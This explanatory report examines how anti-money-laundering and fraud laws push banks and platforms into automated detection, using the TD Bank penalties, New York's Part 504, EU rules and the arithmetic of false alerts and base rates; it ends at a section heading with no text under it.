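# What happens when regulators require automated decision systems instead of restricting them

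## What a detection mandate is and how automated detection works

Some laws limit automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made about them by software alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: consent, contract and authorisation by law. Other laws punish firms for automating too little. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to fail to maintain a compliant anti-money-laundering programme, and agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank had deliberately kept most kinds of payment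 out of its automated monitoring system. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it left about $18.3 trillion in transactions, 92% of its total volume, unmonitored.

TD Bank broke a detection mandate, which is a legal duty that firms can meet, in law or in practice, only by running automated detection. The definition includes "in practice" because a statute may order a firm to monitor its customers without mentioning software. Irish law, for example, requires Coinbase Europe, which provides crypto trading and wallet services, to monitor customer transactions on an ongoing basis. Figures in *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (Central Bank of Ireland, 2025) imply that the firm handled roughly 98 million transactions in twelve months, or about 270,000 a day, which is too many for any compliance department to read by hand.

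Detection mandates matter most in three fields. Banks must look for and report suspected money laundering, which means moving criminal money in ways that hide its origin. Payment firms must screen for fraud, such as a payment made with a stolen card or a transfer that a scammer has tricked the victim into making. Online platforms must find certain illegal posts, images or messages. The action that follows a detection differs by field (a confidential report, a stopped payment, a deleted post), but the detection process is much the same.

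### From payment to report

Suppose a nurse in Dublin sends €9,500 to her brother abroad so he can buy a van. The payment is lawful. Her bank's transaction monitoring, the software that checks payments and accounts for signs of crime, handles it like any other payment.

The software first receives the amount, the time, the two accounts and the countries, and often the nurse's earlier payments and what she told the bank about her job and income. A payment that never reaches the software escapes every later step, and several recent penalties concern this gap. TD Bank left out of its monitoring most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the US network for direct payments between bank accounts. At Coinbase Europe, faulty configuration let more than 30 million transactions through without proper monitoring, 31% of the total while the faults lasted, and the Central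 Bank of Ireland fined the company €21.5 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American Express National Bank in the US, fined it $350 million in October 2026. *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026) reports that the bank's risk assessment concentrated on its fairly small deposit business and gave too little attention to the credit and charge cards that dominate its business. The supervisor also found that the bank had failed to identify and report in time about $13 billion of suspected laundering over a decade.

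Once the software has the nurse's transfer, it checks the payment against rules or gives it a score. *Anti-Money Laundering Systems Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system analyses amounts, frequency, patterns and the parties involved, and generates alerts according to rules and thresholds the bank has set in advance. One rule might flag any transfer abroad above €9,000 from a customer who seldom sends more than €1,000. A statistical model might instead give the transfer a score of 62 out of 100. The threshold is the score, probability or, in a simple rule, fixed amount above which the system flags a case. If the transfer exceeds it, the system produces an alert, which marks the case for review or action.

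A person then reviews the alert. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, describes monitoring as a filter that works on limited data and depends on analysts to decide whether a flagged transaction poses a real danger. The analyst in Dublin might see the brother's name on older transfers, or ask the nurse what the money is for, and close the case. If the explanation is unconvincing, the bank files a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the financial intelligence unit, the national office that collects such reports. Ireland and many other countries call it a suspicious transaction report. Fraud systems often stop a payment before anyone reviews it, because stolen money is hard to get back. Platforms can also block a post before anyone reviews it.

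The last step is feedback. The bank records how each alert ended, and its staff use the record to adjust rules or train the next model. But the record mostly reflects the opinions of the bank's analysts, and a transfer that no rule flagged is recorded as clean even if it wasn't.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

A fixed rule is a condition written by a person. *BlazingAML* (2026), a technical paper on detecting laundering in networks of transactions, lists typical targets: unusually large deposits, transfers that involve high-risk people or countries, and "structuring", which means splitting a sum to keep each piece under a reporting limit. An analyst can trace any alert to the rule that triggered it, but a criminal who works out a rule's limit can stay below it. Rules also stay the same until someone changes them. TD Bank added no new scenarios, the industry's word for such rules, from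 2014 through 2022, although it launched new products in those years and knew of weaknesses in its system.

With machine learning, the bank trains a model on a large set of past transactions instead of writing each condition by hand. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which each past transaction has descriptive features and a label, potentially suspicious or not, and the model learns to predict the label for new ones. The model can pick up combinations of features that no rule-writer thought of. But the labels record suspicion, which can be wrong. If analysts have long treated transfers to the brother's country as suspect, the model will tend to score the nurse's payment higher, even if the analysts found little crime there. The same paper points to growing regulatory pressure for models that people can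 explain and that do not rely without justification on protected characteristics. Written rules are far easier to explain than learned models.

Some models flag unusual transactions without being trained on labels. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compared several methods on SAML-D, a synthetic set of transactions, each correctly labelled as laundering or legitimate. When limited to about one alert per 10,000 transactions, every method that didn't use labels did worse than the models trained on them, and one, Isolation Forest, gave no useful signal. This is weaker evidence against these methods at a real bank, which doesn't have the perfect labels that a synthetic data set supplies.

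Many mandated systems still run on rules. *BlazingAML* states that financial institutions primarily rely on them today. *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, a review, draws on a 2024 paper when it calls the move to machine learning "more of an aspiration than a current reality". The review also reports that banks have recently begun to deploy AI tools that monitor payments continuously, so the balance may have shifted since that paper. A bank can easily combine the two methods by keeping its rules and using a model to rank the alerts they produce.

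### Missed cases and false alarms

Whatever produces the score, the system makes two kinds of error. It can miss a bad case, or it can raise a false positive, an alert on something lawful or harmless. The nurse's transfer would be a false positive. Three further terms describe how often this happens:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly bad before any screening.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.
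- Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the system catches.

The table below uses invented figures. A bank screens 1,000 transfers, of which 10 are criminal, so the base rate is 1%. The software gives each transfer a score from 0 to 100, and the bank can set the threshold at 90, 70 or 50.

| Threshold | Alerts | Correct alerts | False positives | Missed bad cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
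| 90 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 70 | 35 | 7 | 28 | 3 | 20% | 70% |
| 50 | 180 | 9 | 171 | 1 | 5% | 90% |

The software is the same in every row. When the bank lowers the threshold from 90 to 50, it catches five more criminal transfers and raises 170 more false alarms. The nurse, whose score is 62, is not flagged at a threshold of 70 but is one of the 171 false alarms at 50. No threshold eliminates both missed crimes and false alarms. A better model can catch the same number of crimes with fewer false alarms, but somebody still has to choose a threshold, and the choice depends on how bad a missed crime is compared with a needless investigation.

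Precision also depends on something outside the bank's control, the base rate. If the false-alarm rate is the share of lawful cases that the system flags, then:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

In the middle row, the false-alarm rate is 28 out of 990, or 2.8%. If that rate and the recall of 70% stay the same, but only one transfer in 1,000 is criminal instead of one in 100, precision falls from 20% to about 2.4%. It falls only because criminal transfers are rarer.

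Real base rates are hard to know because nobody knows how much crime goes undetected, but Coinbase Europe's reports give a rough idea. When the firm rechecked the 30.4 million transactions it had failed to monitor properly, it filed 2,708 reports, about one for every 11,000 transactions. This doesn't measure crime, since a report is only a suspicion and can cover several transactions, but it suggests that the 1% in the table is too high.

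The Rwandan mobile money paper shows how large the trade-off between precision and recall can be. Its test set held 1.43 million transactions, of which 1,697 were laundering, a base rate of about 0.12%. A simple pair of rules flagged any payment above a high amount and any payment between banks in different countries. These rules raised roughly 150,000 alerts and caught 525 of the laundering transactions, for a recall of 31% and a precision of about 0.35%. Since the rules flagged more than a tenth of all payments, picking the same number at random would have caught around 180. The best-known of the trained models, LightGBM, raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, a precision of 89%. It missed the other 1,633 laundering transactions, so its recall was under 4%.

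These figures do not show that the model is better than the rules, because the two strike different balances between false alerts and missed crime. The researchers set the model's threshold for high precision, which limits false alerts but misses more crime, while the rules flag activity very broadly. A supervisor concerned about missed crime might prefer the rules, provided that someone else pays for reading 150,000 alerts.

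### Credit scoring and fraud detection in the EU AI Act

A single clause in a law can limit some automated decisions and favour others. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places heavier obligations on the providers and users of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Point 5(b) of its list of high-risk uses (*Annex III*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score, but excludes AI "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

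In recital 58 of the Act's preamble, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, lawmakers justify the restriction by saying that credit scores determine access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and that scoring may repeat old patterns of discrimination. The recital describes the exempt systems as ones "provided for by Union law" for detecting fraud in financial services. On that wording, the exemption covers only software that the law itself calls for, a condition that the annex does not contain.

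None of this binds lenders yet. The high-risk rules for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same date.

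The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the exception narrowly, requiring fraud detection to be the system's main intended use. A typical example is a tool that spots forged identity papers or altered bank statements in a loan application. Yet under the same draft, a fraud system stays exempt even if the lender feeds its output into the credit assessment. An applicant whom the software wrongly marks as a fraudster can therefore lose the loan without the protections that the Act attaches to credit scores. The guidelines are not binding, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exception means.

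Anti-money-laundering software falls outside the exception because the European Commission does not regard laundering as financial fraud and because other EU laws already regulate the monitoring. This usually makes little difference, since such software does not normally assess creditworthiness and point 5(b) therefore does not apply to it. Point 5(b) would apply only if a bank tied the monitoring to credit scoring and intended the system for both. The nurse's bank could therefore run its monitor without meeting the high-risk requirements for credit scoring.

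By contrast, the draft guidelines treat an AI system as high-risk if it checks applications for essential public benefits, such as sickness pay, for signs of fraud and passes suspect ones to a case handler. The Commission reasons that a flag alone can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal, which is also true of a bank's fraud flag.

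## How a legal duty becomes compulsory software

Lawmakers and regulators can push a firm into automated detection in four ways:

- The law names a technical measure. EU rules on payment security, which have applied since 2019, require payment firms to have "transaction monitoring mechanisms" that detect unauthorised or fraudulent payments.
- The law sets a duty too large to meet by hand. US banks must report suspicious transactions, and a large bank handles far too many payments for its staff to read.
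- A regulator recommends a measure, and a firm may replace it only if it can show that its alternative meets the same duty. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recommends that certain platforms use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.
- The law makes a firm pay for a harm and leaves the means of prevention to the firm. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most customers whom scammers trick into sending a bank transfer.

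The UK reimbursement rule imposes outcome liability. A payment firm may respond by buying detection software, delaying large payments, telephoning customers or accepting the losses. The other three rules are detection mandates. A large firm with no detection system would probably breach them even if no crime ever passed through it.

Money laundering law relies mostly on volume. It asks banks to notice suspicious payments, and the number of payments does the rest.

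### From cash reports to monitoring software

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, mainly to make banks keep records and report large cash transactions. A bank must still file a report within 15 days when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash, whether in one transaction or several smaller ones. A cashier can apply most of this rule at the counter because it depends on the amount of cash.

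Suspicious activity is harder to recognise. In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require reports of it, and banks began filing suspicious activity reports (SARs) in their modern form in 1996. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, sets out the current test in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank. A bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve illegal funds, that someone designed them to evade the Act, or that, without a reasonable explanation, they have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer. The bank generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts.

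Two parts of this test push banks towards software. A bank can have "reason to suspect" something that nobody there has noticed, if the facts in its own records should have made it suspicious, so it has to search those records. To judge whether a payment is out of character, it must also compare the payment with what that customer usually does, which requires some kind of profile for every customer.

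The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, overhauled banks' role in fighting money laundering, according to *The 9/11 attacks marked a sea change in bank regulation* (Berry, 2026). It required banks and many other financial firms to have an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. A FinCEN rule that took effect in 2018 added customer due diligence, which includes ongoing monitoring to identify and report suspicious transactions, though none of these provisions requires a bank to use a computer.

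Supervisors' expectations come closer to requiring software. US bank supervisors publish a joint manual for their examiners through a council called the FFIEC. Its part on suspicious activity, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, distinguishes manual from automated monitoring. In manual monitoring, staff read reports of certain transactions, such as cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000. In automated monitoring, software applies many rules across all accounts and may adapt to each customer's history. According to the manual, banks that are large, operate in many locations or have many higher-risk customers "typically use" automated systems. This describes common practice and is not a requirement, but an examiner who finds a large bank without such a system is likely to ask why. Even manual monitoring depends on computers, since the bank's or a vendor's systems produce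 the reports, usually filtered by a dollar threshold.

The same manual states that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. Examiners therefore focus on a bank's policies and processes, although they also review individual SAR decisions. Management must document its thresholds, explain why they suit the bank's risks and have the system independently validated. A bank can do this far more easily for software with written settings than for an experienced cashier's judgement.

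Between 2017 and 2023, TD Bank's customers sent or received about 300 million payments through Zelle, a US service for transfers between individuals. That is roughly 120,000 a day from a single product. To spend one minute checking each payment, the bank would have needed about 250 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year, and they would still have missed most patterns that stretched across several accounts.

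### New York's Part 504

In 2016 the New York Department of Financial Services finalised Part 504, a rule specifying what a transaction monitoring system must contain. It applies to firms the department supervises, including state-chartered banks, the New York branches of many foreign banks, money transmitters and cheque cashers. Clifford Chance's *The New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Regulation Clarifying Transaction Monitoring* (2016) points out that supervisors had long expected such firms to monitor transactions. The rule added detailed requirements and a yearly certification. It took effect on 1 January 2017, and the first certification was due on 15 April 2018, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML* (2016).

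Section 504.3(a) requires a programme "reasonably designed" to monitor transactions, after they take place, for possible laundering and other reportable activity. The legal information site Justia reproduces the text as it stood in March 2024. It lists eight attributes, which a firm must have to the extent that they apply to it:

| Clause | What the monitoring programme must have |
|---|---|
| (a)(1) | A basis in the firm's own risk assessment |
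| (a)(2) | Periodic reviews and updates to reflect new laws, warnings and other relevant information |
| (a)(3) | A proper match between laundering risks and the firm's products, services and customers |
| (a)(4) | Detection scenarios with threshold values and amounts |
| (a)(5) | Testing before and after launch, including, where relevant, data mapping, scenario logic and model validation |
| (a)(6) | Documents that set out the current scenarios and their assumptions, parameters and thresholds |
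| (a)(7) | Procedures for investigating alerts, deciding which ones lead to a report and recording the decision |
| (a)(8) | Continuing analysis of whether the scenarios and thresholds are still relevant |

Section 504.3(b) requires a separate filtering programme to stop payments that US sanctions prohibit. The firm must match names and accounts against the sanctions list and test both the matching method and its settings. Filtering leaves less time for human review than monitoring does, because the firm must stop the payment before it goes through.

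For both programmes, Section 504.3(c) requires the firm to identify its data sources, check that the data are accurate and complete, control changes to the system, fund it, employ qualified people and train them, and have a process for selecting any vendor it buys from. The data checks can matter as much as the rules. In June 2023, about 7% of TD Bank's outgoing international wire transfers had the country code "US", and FinCEN found that this coding fault caused the software to miss transfers to high-risk countries.

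Under section 504.3(d), a firm that finds a serious weakness must document the weakness and the planned repair, and make the documents available to the Superintendent, who heads the department.

The rule requires the board to pass a resolution, or a senior officer to make a formal finding, each year that the firm complies (Recor, *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*, 2021). The law firm Paul Hastings warned that directors and senior officers could face significant personal liability. At a large bank, the person who signs has to rely on many others. Standard Chartered's *Fighting Financial Crime Deep dive New York State DFS Rule 504* (2017) names the bank's financial crime compliance department as the signatory, with the board's endorsement, but describes certification as a bank-wide effort involving IT, data management, model governance, internal audit and vendor management.

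The text still allows manual monitoring. Under sections 504.3(a) and (b), the system may be "manual or automated", and section 504.3(c) mentions automated systems only for firms that use them. The department also made the final rule more flexible than its draft. The *Redline of proposed vs final rule* contains the words "at a minimum" before the list of monitoring attributes, and the final text omits them.

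A cheque casher with a few hundred customers could probably comply with a spreadsheet and a careful employee. For a large bank, the manual option is mostly theoretical, because someone would have to certify that staff were applying documented scenarios and thresholds by hand to millions of payments. If New York uses "manual" the way federal examiners do, those staff would still be reading computer-generated reports.

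### The European Union's monitoring duty

The EU's new monitoring duty is much shorter. Its anti-money-laundering regulation, 2024/1624, applies from 10 July 2027 (10 July 2029 for football agents and professional football clubs). Article 26 requires banks and other covered businesses to monitor customer relationships, including transactions. They must check that transactions fit what they know of the customer, the customer's business and the risk, and must detect those that need closer assessment. Article 69 requires a business to report to the financial intelligence unit if it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that funds come from crime.

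Article 26 does not mention software. Unlike New York's rule, it lists no scenarios, thresholds or tests and requires no annual certification. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority is to supply the detail in guidelines, so European banks, like American ones, will look to their supervisors to learn what kind of system is good enough.

The EU's Article 69 applies to transactions of any amount, while the US test for suspicious transactions generally starts at $5,000, so the nurse's bank in Dublin can't exclude a €40 transfer merely because it is small. The regulation will apply directly in every member state, whereas earlier EU directives relied on national laws such as the Irish one that Coinbase Europe broke. Monitoring is not new in Europe, and most large banks there will adapt systems they already run.

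### What the TD Bank orders punished

TD Bank had monitoring software but broke the law by leaving most payments out of it and spending too little on the rest of its compliance work. The bank has a federal charter, so Part 504 did not apply, and the authorities relied on the Bank Secrecy Act.

TD Bank received its penalties on 10 October 2024. *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (IRS, 2024), published by the US tax agency, whose investigators worked on the case, lists a criminal fine of about $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of about $452 million. FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion, the largest penalty it or the Treasury had ever imposed on a deposit-taking institution, and the bank's main federal supervisor, the OCC (2024), imposed $450 million. The total was about $3.09 billion, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024), which is less than the sum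 of the separate figures because the authorities credited some payments against one another's penalties. The bank also accepted five years of probation and outside monitors.

According to the IRS release, TD Bank failed to monitor 92% of transaction volume because of what executives called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget was not supposed to rise from year to year even though profits and risks did. FinCEN's order gives many more details, but TD Bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest.

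According to the order, the bank repeatedly rejected or delayed new rules because they would cost money or produce more alerts. In 2012 a senior manager rejected a rule that staff had proposed for domestic transfers through the automated clearing house. After auditors found in 2018 that the software did not cover every country the bank considered high-risk, managers approved only changes that would not increase false positives. Staff could therefore remove countries from the list but not add any. A later review of the rules for cash machines found that adding all the missing countries would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%. By late 2021 managers were describing new rules as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

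Besides paying for software, the bank needed analysts to review each extra alert, and in 2018 it already had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. When it tested a replacement system in 2023, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the projected volume.

The authorities punished the bank for gaps in coverage and for failing to file reports. FinCEN found that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. It also criticised early adjustments to the rules for concentrating on false positives, because it wanted the bank to examine missed crime as well. None of the violations concerned lawful customers whom the software had wrongly flagged. A compliance officer at another bank could reasonably conclude that too few alerts are riskier than too many.

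That conclusion can go too far, because TD Bank was an extreme case. Its managers knew of large gaps for years and did not tell supervisors how big they were. When one supervisor found the gap in automated clearing house monitoring, the bank replied that it had assessed these payments as low-risk, but it could not find a record of the assessment. The order does not show what would have happened if the record had existed. A bank that leaves some low-risk payments out of its monitoring and records good reasons for doing so is in a much better position.

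FinCEN criticised the way the bank had handled warnings from its staff as well as the gaps in its system, so better software alone would not have satisfied the regulator. In 2021 an employee reported a transaction that led an analyst to a group of accounts with signs of human trafficking. No automated alert had flagged the activity. Branch staff also reported members of a network that moved more than $400 million through the bank, but a manager told them to stop sending reports about those customers for six months because an investigation was already open.

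The settlement included reviews of data governance and of individual employees' conduct, with recommendations on the bank's compliance culture. The essay *The Question Concerning Technology in Compliance* objects to such combinations, arguing that compliance through technology and compliance through culture undermine each other. It also argues that enforcement authorities should stop forcing firms into "de facto mandatory compliance structures". That phrase is a good description of the US path, because examiners and penalties have made software compulsory for large banks where the statute did not. The claim that technology and culture conflict fits TD Bank less well, because the bank's reluctance to spend money hampered both its software and the staff who raised concerns.

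### Who interprets the law when software applies it

When TD Bank installed its monitoring system in 2008, it used its vendor's "off-the-shelf" rules without considering whether they suited its products or risks. Some banks build their own software, but many buy it, and according to the examiners' manual, most vendor systems come with standard reports for suspicious activity. Under the manual, each bank should set its own criteria, but until a bank changes the standard settings, the vendor decides what counts as suspicious.

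The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger had already described the general problem in "Technologies of Compliance", a 2010 article on how financial firms automate risk management. He argues that regulators often prefer broad principles to exact rules, so that firms can apply their own knowledge and judgement. Large firms are too complex to do this by hand, so they turn to software. But software needs exact instructions, and the programmers who write them have to decide what the principle means. In a 2009 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Caroline Bradley writes that the code turns principles back into rules, and that the law in operation may differ from the law that regulators issued.

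The nurse's bank must check that her payments are consistent with what it knows about her. Suppose she has sent her brother €500 a month for a year and earns €48,000 a year. One programmer might flag any transfer of more than ten times the customer's monthly average, which would include her €9,500 payment. Another might flag only transfers above a quarter of yearly income, which is €12,000 in her case, so the payment would go through without an alert. Both rules are plausible readings of the duty, and the regulation does not specify which one to use.

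Bamberger's second concern is that hardly anyone sees the choice, because firms and vendors develop compliance software in private, whereas legislators and regulators make law in public. In *Regtech, Compliance and Technology Judgement Rule*, Packin (2018) restates the argument that even a firm's managers may not fully understand how its programs have changed the law in applying it. Lawyers, programmers and risk managers each understand part of the system and communicate imperfectly, so the software can become a source of risk. Bamberger objects to leaving legal interpretation to "private third-parties invisible to regulators". He would require more transparency, give regulators more technical expertise and keep a place for human judgement.

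TD Bank's monitoring of Zelle shows how a bank's choice of alert settings can leave a service barely monitored. The bank told at least one supervisor that its existing scenarios covered Zelle, but didn't give their thresholds. One scenario raised an alert when an account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. Zelle's limits were $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the alert only by sending the full 30-day limit within those five days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month.

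The case only partly supports Bamberger, because programmers did not impose these thresholds without managers' knowledge. Staff warned that the scenarios were unsuitable, and managers delayed better ones. The vendor's original settings mattered less than the bank's failure to change them. The bank left them unchanged partly because it stopped adding rules while it upgraded the system and again while it moved to a new vendor.

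One reply to Bamberger is that software makes compliance more consistent and easier to audit. Two analysts may treat the same transfer differently, and one analyst may treat it differently on different days. A program applies the same rule every time and can record each result. Packin, who shares many of Bamberger's worries, accepts that compliance technology reduces human error, helps firms keep up with new rules and improves governance. The TD Bank case also supports this reply, since FinCEN could compare the Zelle threshold with the Zelle limits because both were exact numbers. It would have had a harder time reconstructing what hundreds of analysts had regarded as unusual.

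Better tools could make the translation from law to code easier to check. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for turning statutes into working code, designed so that lawyers and programmers can read and revise the same text. This is meant to prevent the serious errors that arise when the two groups work separately. Such a language is likely to help most with laws that specify a calculation, such as a tax or a benefit. It could express a threshold for unusual transfers precisely, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

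People may also trust a translation of law into code too easily. *Code-ifying the Law*, by Escher, Bilik and colleagues, reports that flawed legal software has ended children's healthcare and led to fraud charges against innocent people. In its experiment, law and computer science students turned legal text into code. Most were confident in their literal versions and thought others could use the code for legal advice. The Berkman Klein Center's 2024 summary, also titled *Code-ifying the Law*, quotes the study's conclusion that the divide between the two disciplines is "fertile ground for errors, misunderstandings, and policy distortions". The experiment did not test bank monitoring, but a standard such as "reason to suspect" is at least as open to interpretation as most statutes.

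Consistency also has a drawback, because a mistake in a rule affects every customer the rule applies to, rather than just the cases one analyst handles. If several banks use the same vendor's default settings, they may all miss the same crime.

An audit can show what a rule does without showing why anyone chose it. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) argues that explaining how a public authority's decision software works does not reveal why the coder read the law in a particular way. Part 504 partly meets this objection because it requires firms to document the assumptions behind their scenarios as well as the thresholds. Federal examiners also expect management to explain why its settings suit the bank's risks. These requirements make the choices more visible to supervisors than Bamberger feared. They don't help the nurse, who cannot see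 the rule that flagged her. Banks have a good reason for this secrecy, since a launderer who knew the threshold could stay below it.

Cheaper software may give lawmakers even less reason for restraint. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm 2025) predicts that AI will bring the cost of most compliance work close to zero, with low-cost consultancies selling it to small firms as well as large ones. The prediction covers tasks such as reading rules, assessing risks and writing reports, but not the changes in conduct that a law demands. Ohm expects duties that require people to consult one another to be hard to automate. He also warns that legislators might respond with rules too complex for people to understand. Cheaper analysis of money-laundering alerts would weaken TD Bank's main excuse for leaving payments unmonitored, but it would also make it easier to impose duties that no firm could meet without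 a vendor's software.

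## Why mandated monitoring produces more alerts than people can review

Very few payments are criminal, so even a good monitoring system raises far more alerts on lawful payments than on criminal ones. Precision, the share of alerts that flag criminal payments, depends on the base rate, the recall and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of lawful payments that the system flags. It does not depend on the number of payments, so a larger bank with the same system and base rate as a smaller one has the same precision but more alerts to review.

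Suppose a bank screens 10 million payments in a month. One in 10,000 is criminal, or 1,000 in total, and the system catches 900 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 lawful payments, which adds 99,990 false alerts, so about 0.9% of all alerts are correct. If each alert takes 30 minutes to review, the bank needs about 50,000 hours, or about 336 analysts who each spend 150 hours a month on alerts. In the table, recall stays at 90% while the false-alarm rate falls.

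| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 50,445 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% | 5,450 |
| 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% | 950 |

Even the system in the first row is useful. A payment picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being criminal, while a flagged payment has a chance of about 1 in 112, which is about 90 times higher. Catching all 1,000 criminal payments would raise precision only to 1%. Lawful payments outnumber criminal ones by 9,999 to 1, so precision depends almost entirely on how many lawful payments the system flags.

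Many rules apply to a customer's activity over days or weeks, so one alert can cover dozens of payments. The formula still holds if the bank counts customers instead of payments, but the base rate will be different.

Computer security teams have the same problem. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) recounts Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that a detector must be extremely accurate to perform acceptably because attacks are so rare in network traffic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) calculates that, with typical false-alarm rates, traffic volumes from 2011 and analysts who each clear 12 alerts an hour, an organisation would need more than 37,000 analysts on every shift.

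A bank under a detection mandate has less freedom to switch off a noisy rule than a company that monitors its own network. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) reports that FinCEN has fined banks for capping alerts at the number their existing investigators could handle.

### Alerts and review time at real banks

Published figures on real alerts come mostly from banks, their trade groups and the firms that sell to them. Redhead, for example, worked in HSBC's financial crime team for seven years before he joined the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank. The research arm of Swift, the bank messaging network, paid for his study. He conducted 63 interviews with experts in compliance, regulation, law enforcement and related fields between March and August 2020, and combined their estimates with industry surveys.

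Redhead estimates that roughly 70% to 95% of alerts are false positives and 2% to 10% lead to a report. Two interviewees had seen 20% to 30% of alerts become reports. The reporting rate also depends on the business. Redhead quotes figures from the consultancy EY of 14% in retail banking, 5% for corporate customers, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets.

Banks call the first of these figures the "false positive rate", which is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate in the formula. The banks' figure is the share of alerts that are wrong. It would be 99.1% in the first row of the table, even though the system flags only 1% of lawful payments.

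The figures also depend on who decides that an alert is false. Redhead counts an alert as a false positive if investigators find the activity neither unusual nor suspicious. *Are You Too Negative About False Positives?*, by the research firm Datos Insights, quotes the US bank supervisor's definition, which covers flagged transactions that turn out not to need a suspicious activity report. Under either definition, an alert about a launderer with a convincing story counts as a false positive. Banks usually learn that they missed a fraud when the victim calls, but a European investigator told Redhead that launderers "don't leave a calling card".

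A bank only has to suspect a crime to file a report, so the share of alerts that become reports can be much higher than the precision in the table, which is the share that involve actual crime. For example, 5% of alerts could become reports when only 1% involve crime.

The largest published count of alerts is in *Getting to Effectiveness*, by the Bank Policy Institute, an advocacy group for large American banks. In 2017, the 19 member banks that took part reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. The ratio is rough because several alerts can feed one report and some reports start with a tip from staff. The banks employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. If each alert took 30 minutes, the reviews alone would have taken 8 million hours, more than a quarter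 of what 14,000 full-time employees work in a year.

Sanctions screening has an even lower base rate. The same banks reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, and some found no sanctioned customers.

The time a bank needs to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) is in dispute. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, while the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) reports 21.41 hours, based on answers from 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets each. In the survey, each bank divided the yearly working hours of its SAR-related staff by the number of SARs it filed. The result can include time spent on cases that ended without a report, while a narrow estimate covers only the report itself. If a bank filed one report per 25 alerts and spent 30 minutes on each alert, the alerts would account for 12.5 of the 21.41 hours. The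 survey leaves out the cost of designing and maintaining the system, and it excludes reports that concern only fraud.

A supervisor who wants to know the cost of monitoring has to count the alerts that lead nowhere, and the institute's method accounts for these better than the official estimate does. But the institute has an obvious interest in a high number. It sent the survey to FinCEN to argue that the official estimate was too low, and its president used the results to criticise bank examiners.

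Most of this money pays for people to handle alerts. A specialist at a software vendor told Redhead that handling typically accounts for more than 90% of an alert's cost. Once a bank owns the software, most of the cost of a new rule comes from following up the alerts it produces.

Reports from branch staff are far more selective than automated alerts. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of staff reports lead to a suspicious transaction report, because employees usually check whether the activity makes sense before they refer it. This comparison makes staff look somewhat better than they are, since nobody counts the payments they saw and ignored. Staff also see only a small share of a large bank's transactions.

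#### The "95% false positives" claim

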